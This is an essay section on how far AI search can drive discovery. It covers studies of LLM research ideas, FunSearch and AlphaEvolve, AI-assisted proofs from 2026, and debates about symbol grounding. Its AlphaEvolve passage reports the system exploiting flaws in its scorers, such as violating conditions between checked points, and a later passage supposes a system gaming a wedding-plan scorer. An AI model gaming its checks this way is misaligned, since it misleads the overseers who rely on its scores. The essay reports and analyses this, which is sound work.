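There is better evidence about how often models recombine existing ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, collected 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier papers that each one seemed to build on. Nine models read summaries of the earlier papers and proposed ideas, and another model sorted both these ideas and those in the published papers by type. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. In a closer comparison with two of the models, people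 were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing part of an existing method. The models had only one attempt each, whereas the human ideas came from finished papers.

These models rely on recombination far more than researchers do. But more than a third of each model's ideas were of other types, so this looks like a strong tendency rather than a limit. Heninger could still call those ideas subtler recombinations. On 80 mathematics problems, the four models in *Beyond Accuracy* also found 50 valid strategies that were missing from the human solutions used for comparison.

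### Whether the ideas are any good

In the largest recent test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, and the models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared these with papers from the first eight months of 2026, scoring parts of each idea separately, such as the problem, the approach and the research plan. By its measure, the 2026 papers overlapped with one another by only 11% to 14%, and the models' proposals overlapped with those papers 18% as much on average. The proposals matched the papers much more often on the problem than on the approach. Making a set of proposals up to 17 times larger increased the overlap only a little.

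A model with better ideas than people would also match the human papers poorly, so a low match doesn't by itself show that a model's ideas are bad. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest marks to Llama 4 Scout, which matched the human papers best of the six models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart averaged 47, which is evidence against their being brilliant ideas that people had overlooked.

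The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The human researchers had already done the work described in their papers and could drop ideas that failed. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals were by AI, which may have affected their marks. Several of the models were small and cheap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers for soundness and contribution, though not for expected success.

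In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, 49 researchers each wrote one idea, and 79 experts reviewed these alongside an AI system's best ideas, all rewritten in the same style. The AI ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, with no clear difference in feasibility. But as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, the system chose from a large number of samples, while each person contributed one idea. Most of the researchers had thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

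A follow-up tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one. They spent about 100 hours each and wrote short papers, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
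|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all three measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but there were so few projects that this difference could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the initial scores overstated the quality of the AI ideas.

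A generator that produces mostly bad ideas could still be useful if someone could pick out the good ones with little effort. Language models are not yet reliable at this. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons by experts and used them to test 14 models as judges. The models often disagreed with the experts, especially about whether an idea was feasible. Experts are not very consistent either. In the 2024 study, when each idea's reviewers were split into two halves, the halves agreed about which ideas were good only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

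Running the experiment is a better test, and in some fields a computer can do it. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs them and shows the model the results. The model then proposes variations on the successful ideas, along with some new ones. The researchers tried this on two problems in AI research:

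- **Teaching a small model mathematics.** The search raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course had reached 68.8% on the same task.
- **Training a small language model quickly.** The search cut the time needed to reach a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human entry in a public contest took 2.1 minutes.

On the second problem, one model did much better when it saw the results of earlier experiments than when it wrote the same number of proposals without them. Some of the ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, though the models had not looked anything up. But only one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, kept improving as the search continued, while the other two soon levelled off.

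The same team also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. The average idea got better but the best one did not, and the model learned to favor safe ideas. Two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start of training and 119 by the end.

### Copies of one model and groups of people

Running many copies of an AI model speeds up a search most when each copy tries something different. But the copies start from the same probabilities, so they tend to try the same things. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each person or session proposed ten fitness products, which the researchers sorted by fitness goal, psychological need and product type. The people's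 ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, and the model's covered 89.

A single session added new categories of ideas at almost the same rate as a single person, but different sessions started with similar ideas. The first ideas were even more alike with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those from ten of its sessions covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 14.3 for the first ideas of ten people. The figure would be 3 if all ten ideas fell into the same categories.

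Better instructions can make the copies' ideas more varied. When the researchers gave each GPT-4o session a randomly chosen identity, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the total rose to 208, the same as for people. Identities based on well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised it only to 164. The model's ideas became more varied than people's when it also had to list short titles first and revise them to be more different. Reasoning doesn't always increase variety. Two of the models that Chen and colleagues tested gave less varied answers when they reasoned at length, perhaps because nobody had asked them for variety.

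Using several different models may add less variety than one would expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured similarity by the cosine between vectors that represent the answers. For 79% of the requests, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

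These numbers make the models look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same request typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas are different. Pairs of answers in the original study were still two to three times as likely as those pairs to have a similarity above 0.8, so some of the repetition was real. When 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since ancient Greece, and the original study did not include human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

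Judging ideas one at a time can hide how repetitive they are. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a thousand proposals could each seem new compared with the published literature and still follow only a few templates. Science may be narrowing in a similar way. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans report in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive almost five times as many citations as those who don't, while science as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of topics. They can't fully establish that AI is the cause. Much of the AI they studied analyses data rather than suggesting ideas, so the narrowing need not come from AI generating repetitive ideas.

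On premise 4, machines are far ahead of people in the number of proposals they can write, but their lead is much smaller in the number of different ideas. Nobody has shown that their untested ideas are better than those of experts. Their lack of variety is partly due to how people use them, since assigning them identities and instructions can make their ideas more varied, but a varied list of fitness products is not necessarily a list of good ones. A million copies of one model should not count as a million researchers unless they have different information, instructions or experience. Repetition matters least where a computer can also test the ideas, because a fast generator can then be useful even if most of its proposals are wasted.

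## Mathematics and code, where a computer can check each idea

Formal mathematics comes closest to the space that the search argument describes. A mathematician chooses a language, some starting assumptions (axioms) and rules of inference. A *formal proof* is a string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A computer can list all strings in order of length and check each one, so it can eventually find any given proof in the system. Premise 1 therefore holds here, because finding a proof means finding a member of a definite set. The computer can also recognize a proof without a human reader, unlike a meaningful book in the Library of Babel.

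Programs called proof assistants do the checking. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a small "kernel" inside such a program checks each step against basic logical rules, however the step was found. The language model that suggests steps can therefore be very unreliable. It proposes a next step based on what remains to be proved, and the kernel rejects the step if it is invalid. Most of the recent results use Lean, a proof assistant whose library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of formalised mathematics.

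### Why nobody can say how long a proof search will take

Exhaustive search is as hopeless here as in any library of texts. The thief at the strongbox needs at most 10,000 tries, but someone looking for a proof often cannot calculate the maximum number of tries.

A theory is *undecidable* if no program can determine, for every statement, whether the theory proves it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that such theories exist, and any consistent theory strong enough for ordinary mathematics is one of them. For an undecidable theory, no computable function of a theorem's length puts a limit on the length of its shortest proof. The argument is short:

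1. Suppose there were such a function, f, so that every theorem n symbols long had a proof of at most f(n) symbols.
2. Given any statement of length n, a computer could calculate f(n) and check every string up to that length.
3. If one of the strings proved the statement, it would be a theorem. If none did, it would not be.
4. The computer could then decide every statement, which is impossible in an undecidable theory.

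So whatever limit you set on proof length, even 10 to the power 10^n, some theorem's shortest proof is longer. There may also be no proof to find, since Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this strength can neither prove nor refute some statements.

This result is about the worst case, so it does not show that the theorems mathematicians care about have enormous proofs, and many clearly don't. It also does not apply to some branches of mathematics. For example, Alfred Tarski found a procedure that settles every question in elementary geometry, although it can take impractically long.

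A searcher that finds good lemmas, which are general results proved on the way to a theorem, can prove theorems that no practical increase in speed would let it prove otherwise. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that some theorems have fairly short proofs that use lemmas but only gigantic proofs without them. The length of the lemma-free proofs grows like a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), and a tower of only five 2s is a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

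### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

The solution to many mathematical problems is an object rather than a proof, and a computer can score the object directly. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which searches for programs that build such objects.

Its best-known problem resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. There are 81 cards, and the largest collection with no set has 20. Mathematicians call a collection with no set a cap set, and they also study versions of the problem with more than four features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards and about 10^1,975 possible collections, and the largest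 known cap set had 496 cards.

FunSearch searched for a larger one as follows:

1. A person wrote a scorer, which checks that a collection contains no set and returns its size. They also wrote a short program that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set. The function that assigns the priorities started out trivial and gave every card the same value.
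2. FunSearch picked two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring those with high scores, and put them in a prompt in order of score.
3. A language model wrote a new function to follow them.
4. The computer ran the new function, discarded it if it crashed or took too long, and otherwise scored the collection it built.
5. The function went into the database with its score, and the loop started again.

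After running an enormous number of times, this loop produced a cap set with 512 cards. The language model did not change during the search, so all the learning was in the database, which FunSearch divided into separate populations. Every few hours, FunSearch replaced the worse half of these populations with new ones started from the best programs in the others, so that the search did not settle too early on one approach.

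FunSearch's results are programs, so people can read them. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that one function it had found treated certain groups of coordinates as interchangeable, a symmetry FunSearch had not labelled. They restricted the search to objects with that symmetry and obtained a better result.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), uses a more general version of the same loop:

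| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What a person supplies | A scorer, a fixed program and a starting function | A scorer, a starting program and often written advice |
| What the model varies | One function of about 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| What the scorer returns | One number, within minutes | One or more numbers, sometimes after hours |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |

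AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. It also sped up a component used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

### What AlphaEvolve could not do

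In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, its broadest test in mathematics. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction in most cases and improved on it in several.

AlphaEvolve was often used to evolve programs that search for an answer, instead of programs that build one directly. Each program had a fixed time to find the best object it could. Language models are slow compared with ordinary code, but each search program they proposed could quickly test a huge number of candidates. In another mode, AlphaEvolve had to write a single program that worked for problems of many sizes, which sometimes revealed a general pattern.

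The most complete success was with finite versions of a Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions. Two other AI systems then worked on the proof. Deep Think proved that the construction worked for infinitely many cases, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve's constructions prompted Tao to write a separate paper with a better construction.

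AlphaEvolve often exploited faults in a scorer instead of solving the problem. For example, if a condition must hold at every point of a curve but the scorer checks only a thousand points, a program can earn a high score by breaking the condition between those points. The researchers had to make such scorers stricter. AlphaEvolve also did poorly on some problems about the distribution of primes, even with expert hints. It found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but those conjectures may be true. On many problems, the results were better when an expert wrote the advice in the prompt.

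This kind of search can show that something exists by producing it, but showing that nothing better exists requires a proof that covers every possible candidate.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. Computers have checked more than 12 trillion zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one cannot prove the hypothesis.

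The proof that Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's Claude consists of 175,187 Lean files, or about 17 million lines. It also establishes the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a family of related functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that he released none of the written versions because they ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Torres also lists four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed for any AI-generated Lean proof. The code has to compile, and the theorem it establishes has to be the intended one. The Lean version of that theorem must mean the same as the version mathematicians write in ordinary language, and the proof must not exploit a bug in the kernel. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's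 three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. In separate checks, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that this kernel accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. The problem had been open for 167 years, and Lean's community certified the result the day after the announcement.

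On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted it. People also tend to find long proofs first. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to nearly prove that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six.

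The method derives from a simple proof that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969. He proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, which André Weil had first proved by much harder means. Stepanov counted the points on a curve by constructing a function that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100, for example, has at most 100 zeros. If it is so flat at each zero that the zero counts five times, there can be at most 20 points. The number of times a zero counts is called its *multiplicity*, and you detect it by differentiating the function. Stepanov's approach did not carry over to ordinary primes because whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

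Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of who did what. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work toward a similar situation for the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". To replace multiplicity, they used a chain of theta lifts, existing tools for carrying highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested that for a weighted count of primes up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge presents this as a step that would astonish other mathematicians.

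It is harder to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that in March Tao expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to contain such a connection, but very few people can judge. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts said they could not make sense of Alpöge's outline. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements without proving any of them outright. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

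### Two more results in December

The next two results are counterexamples. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space about a vertical axis moves most points, but every point on the axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved transformations of this general kind, on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space, the setting for much of quantum mechanics. The question was whether every such operator must have a closed invariant subspace, meaning one that includes its own limits, apart from the trivial cases of a single point and the whole space.

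The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checkers. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s, so mathematicians already knew this general type of answer. Enflo's counterexample took up about 100 journal pages. The new paper is short enough for people to study, so a proof found by a machine can be readable.

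Two days later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers by an internal model. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the papers construct "exotic" spheres. You can stretch an exotic sphere continuously into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly, because the stretching always introduces corners or creases. The main result is proved in Lean.

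John Milnor had discovered exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, so the concept was 70 years old. Mathematicians also had plenty of candidates in four dimensions. The 2010 paper *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture*, by Michael Freedman and three colleagues, describes a computer search for evidence that some candidates were exotic. The search found none, and another mathematician showed that a large family of the candidates were ordinary. The search was difficult because no known calculation could distinguish an exotic sphere from a disguised ordinary one. Lean can check a proof that a space is exotic, but it can't determine whether a space is exotic without a proof.

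### How much came from people

These results involved very different amounts of human help. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, in an article that Torres summarises, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Kakaes also calls the Riemann proof unusual among recent results because it seems to have needed its guide's expertise. The Riemann proof is therefore the most famous result but weaker evidence of independent discovery than many obscure ones.

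How much credit earlier mathematicians deserve is a separate question. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, said that the model used difficult mathematics by humans but that no human deserves credit for the solution itself. Credit is more disputed for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced a solution in September, but Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem, said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that the key ideas came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba.

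Every mathematician uses other people's work, so the machines' results are no less real for doing so, but this reliance affects what they imply about the future. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a lecture by Tao, points out that AI systems learn from theories that people spent centuries rebuilding into a clear and general form. A result enters this body of knowledge when mathematicians have given it "its right proof rather than its first proof". If machines can draw only on theories that people have already tidied up, their progress might slow as they use up the connections among those theories, but it need not if they can also do the tidying. The 76,000-line proof is a small sign that they can at least shorten proofs.

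AI systems also seem to prove theorems differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* relied on. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and the pattern held across different models. AI research proposals also resemble one another, but similarity is less of a problem in mathematics, where a single valid proof is enough. If people and machines tend to try different routes, each may also find proofs that the other would miss. AI systems that favor similar routes could still leave whole regions of possible proofs unexplored, and Physics World quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom's impression that AI does much better in some types of mathematics than in others.

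### Choosing problems and inventing concepts

For problems that someone has already stated, premise 4 is now very well supported in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the earlier suspicion that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He says the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. A week before the announcement, a forecasting site still put the solution at 2035, and Williams reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050.

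But people, not the machine, posed all five problems. Bernhard Riemann posed his in 1859. After OpenAI's August results, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the rules of chess define what it means to win, but the rules of logic don't determine which theorems are worth proving. A computer can generate true statements forever, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5, without producing anything a mathematician would want to read.

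Machines can pose questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes algorithms that state a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with little human help. Programs posed questions before language models existed. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures about networks, and well-known mathematicians, including Paul Erdős, worked on some of them. In 1976 Douglas Lenat's program AM started with simple concepts about sets and arrived at prime numbers. Lenat later concluded that AM had depended heavily on its programming language, Lisp, because small changes to a definition in Lisp often happened to produce another meaningful mathematical concept. BACON had much the same weakness, because its programmers had supplied the right variables.

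A harder kind of invention is forming a new concept before there is anything to prove. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives the example of Turing's 1936 paper. Turing saw that a clerk following a rulebook could be described as a mathematical object, now called a Turing machine. A proof checker could have verified the theorems that followed, but it could not have judged whether studying clerks was a good idea. The value of that idea became clear over decades, as other people used the concept for problems Turing had not considered.

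The 2026 proofs may contain concepts of this quality. Using √X theta lifts in a row might be the start of a new theory, or just a trick that works once. The best evidence would be other mathematicians using the idea elsewhere, and a few weeks is too short for that. A model's conjectures would need a similar test. Experts would judge them alongside human conjectures without knowing which were which, then wait to see which ones led to further results.

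### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks, though they still expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. If the chasm is real, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence of how soon AI will design a good school system or a new theory of mind.

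The contrast fits the finding that experts rated AI research proposals well below published papers for expected success. There is also good reason to expect it, because developers can train a model on millions of its own attempts and reward the correct ones if a computer can check the answers. Feedback is slower, more expensive and often wrong when only an expert can judge the answer.

Yudkowsky replies that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including making better AI. If so, progress on such tasks may be enough for an intelligence explosion. Williams thinks this is possible, but also that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Models could then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

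AlphaEvolve provides some support for Yudkowsky. Its scorer could measure how fast a component ran, and the result shortened training for the next Gemini models. But the reduction was 1%, and it came from the part of AI research that is easiest to measure. A scorer for all of AI research would have to measure whether a new model is more capable in general, and developers still disagree about how to do that.

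People can also turn some open-ended tasks into checkable ones. For example, referees used to judge every new mathematical proof by reading it, and Lean can now do part of that job. But Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof, so checking the Lean proof does not establish that the written one is right. Outside mathematics, what a scorer checks is usually further from the actual goal. A wedding plan with no guests could satisfy a scorer that checks the budget, the seating and the travel times, and a system as good at finding loopholes as AlphaEvolve might produce such a plan.

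## How symbols relate to the world they describe

The program Lean can check a proof about prime numbers without any data from outside the computer, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its symbols stand for. A battery design also consists of symbols, but it is good only if real lithium behaves as described. Some critics therefore doubt that an AI system could make rapid discoveries about the physical world just by manipulating symbols.

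These critics make two different objections. The first, about meaning, is that if a machine links its symbols only to other symbols, those symbols may not refer to anything. If so, the machine has no ideas of its own, only text that people can read as ideas. The second, about representation, is that every description leaves something out, so a search within one may never reach the factor that matters. A machine could then have ideas and still get no closer to good ones by thinking faster.

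### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes back fluent answers, but doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running a program also just follows rules for symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

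Some readers reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Others propose adding cameras and microphones. Searle rejected both replies. According to *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025), he answered that the sensors would supply "just more Chinese". The paper argues that the story is too generous to computers, since the man in the room at least understands the rulebook and knows that Chinese is a language. It concludes that anyone who thinks a symbol-manipulating system understands something must explain how, but not that such understanding is impossible.

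In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, instead of meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters to look up, never to the horse or tree that a word refers to.

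Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that he aimed his argument only at programs made of explicit symbols and rules, and that he proposed a solution. In his proposal, a neural network would learn to recognise some basic categories through the senses, and definitions could then supply the rest. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader would already need to know. If a dictionary defines a foal as a young horse and a sapling as a young tree, a reader who knows "young", "horse" and "tree" can learn the other two. But if it defines "hot" as "not cold" and "cold" as "not hot", the reader has to learn one of them in some other way.

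Unlike Harnad's dictionary, language models compute with vectors whose positions reflect how people use words. These vectors hold far more information than a list of definitions would, but in a model trained only on text, all of that information comes from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as the claim that no system, however large, can learn meaning from linguistic form alone.

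### Whether a language model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with a story in which ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants haven't said anything. Then Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. He has said something about Peano, though it is false because Gödel was the one who proved this.

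Luke's word refers to Peano even though he has never met Peano and has read only one sentence about him, which was false. So his knowledge and experience can't connect the word to the man. The connection runs through other people, from those who knew Peano to the writer of the sentence Luke read. Similarly, many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can. Philosophers call this view of reference *externalism*.

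A language model's training text has the same history as the sentence Luke read. If externalism is right, the model's words can refer even though it has no eyes or hands. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to write "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things outside. But a language model may not belong to a community of speakers in the way that Luke and Izzy do. Membership may require an intention, perhaps unconscious, to use words as others use them, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such intentions.

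Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that some models trained only on text can refer to the world, especially if developers have trained them further on people's judgements of their answers. They do not claim that these models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because people did the grounding when they wrote the training text.

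If a machine borrows the meanings of its words from people, it may lack the words for a new discovery, since a new theory may need a name for something nobody has observed. But human theorists face the same difficulty. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it. An astronomer in Berlin found the planet, Neptune, within a degree of the predicted place on the first night of looking. Le Verrier later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it does not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularities with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier worked with symbols both times, and it took observations to show that "Neptune" referred to a planet and "Vulcan" did not.

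The objection about meaning is therefore a weak reason to expect slow discovery. If a language model writes the formula for a molecule that cures a disease, chemists can make it and patients will recover, whether or not the formula meant anything inside the computer. A search can succeed even if its symbols have meaning only to the people who use its results, as long as the symbols carry enough information about the world to lead it to good candidates.

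### Lysford's argument that there is no complete list of facts

The objection about representation is more serious. The blogger Lysford set it out in a 2021 post on Desystemize, using four fallacies that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had identified in people's thinking about AI:

- Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Lysford compares this to buying a virtual reality headset that shows a perfect Statue of Liberty, and thinking that you are now closer to New York. A program that does one thing people need intelligence for may have found a shortcut that leads nowhere else.
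- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines. In fact, computers beat champions at Go long before they could do many things that children find easy.
- A program does what its label says. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether it still seemed to understand anything.
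- Intelligence is all in the brain. Lysford objects that thinking also depends on contact with the world, since someone has to decide which details to record before any program can work on them.

Games suit computers because all their possible states are known in advance. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. But anyone can describe one completely by going through the points in order. Lysford contrasts this with working out a friend's mood before a concert. The friend is excited, but also nervous about being out of shape, distracted by their mother's recovery from surgery, and glad to have something else to think about. Nobody had listed this mood in advance. A person creates a description to fit the friend, and could have paid attention to different details.

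On this view, there is no universal list of facts for an intelligent system to process. There are infinitely many ways to record a situation, and each one makes different decisions possible. When an AI system is trained on a dataset that someone else collected, that person has already done much of the work by choosing which states to record, and the system is "only going to be as smart as those states are useful".

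Lysford uses this point against the scenario, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI rewrites itself millions of times over a weekend and far surpasses humans by Monday. To keep becoming more intelligent, the AI would have to choose new kinds of facts to record. It could learn whether it had chosen the right ones only by acting on them and seeing what happened, because new analyses of the old dataset cannot reveal what nobody put into it. Lysford concludes that "becoming more intelligent happens in experimental time, not computer time", since the AI would have to wait for the world's processes to unfold.

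A medical case from the 1840s shows how a missing variable can block progress. The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, and far more women died of childbed fever in the one that trained medical students than in the one that trained midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis considered crowding, diet and even the route a priest took through the wards, but none of these explained the difference. In 1847 a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and Semmelweis realised that students were carrying something from corpses to patients on their hands. He made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. A computer with all the hospital's statistics could have shown at once that the clinic made a difference, but it couldn't have found a correlation with contaminated hands, because nobody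 had recorded whose hands were contaminated.

But the case also shows the limits of Lysford's argument, because Semmelweis needed no new instrument to think of the missing variable. A fast thinker who knew what students did each morning could have listed every difference between the two clinics, including the autopsies, and suggested a test for each. A searcher can also propose new variables, as Simon argued in defence of BACON. The test still took weeks on a real ward, and how much such delays matter depends on the field. In AI research, the experiments are programs, so experimental time is partly computer time.

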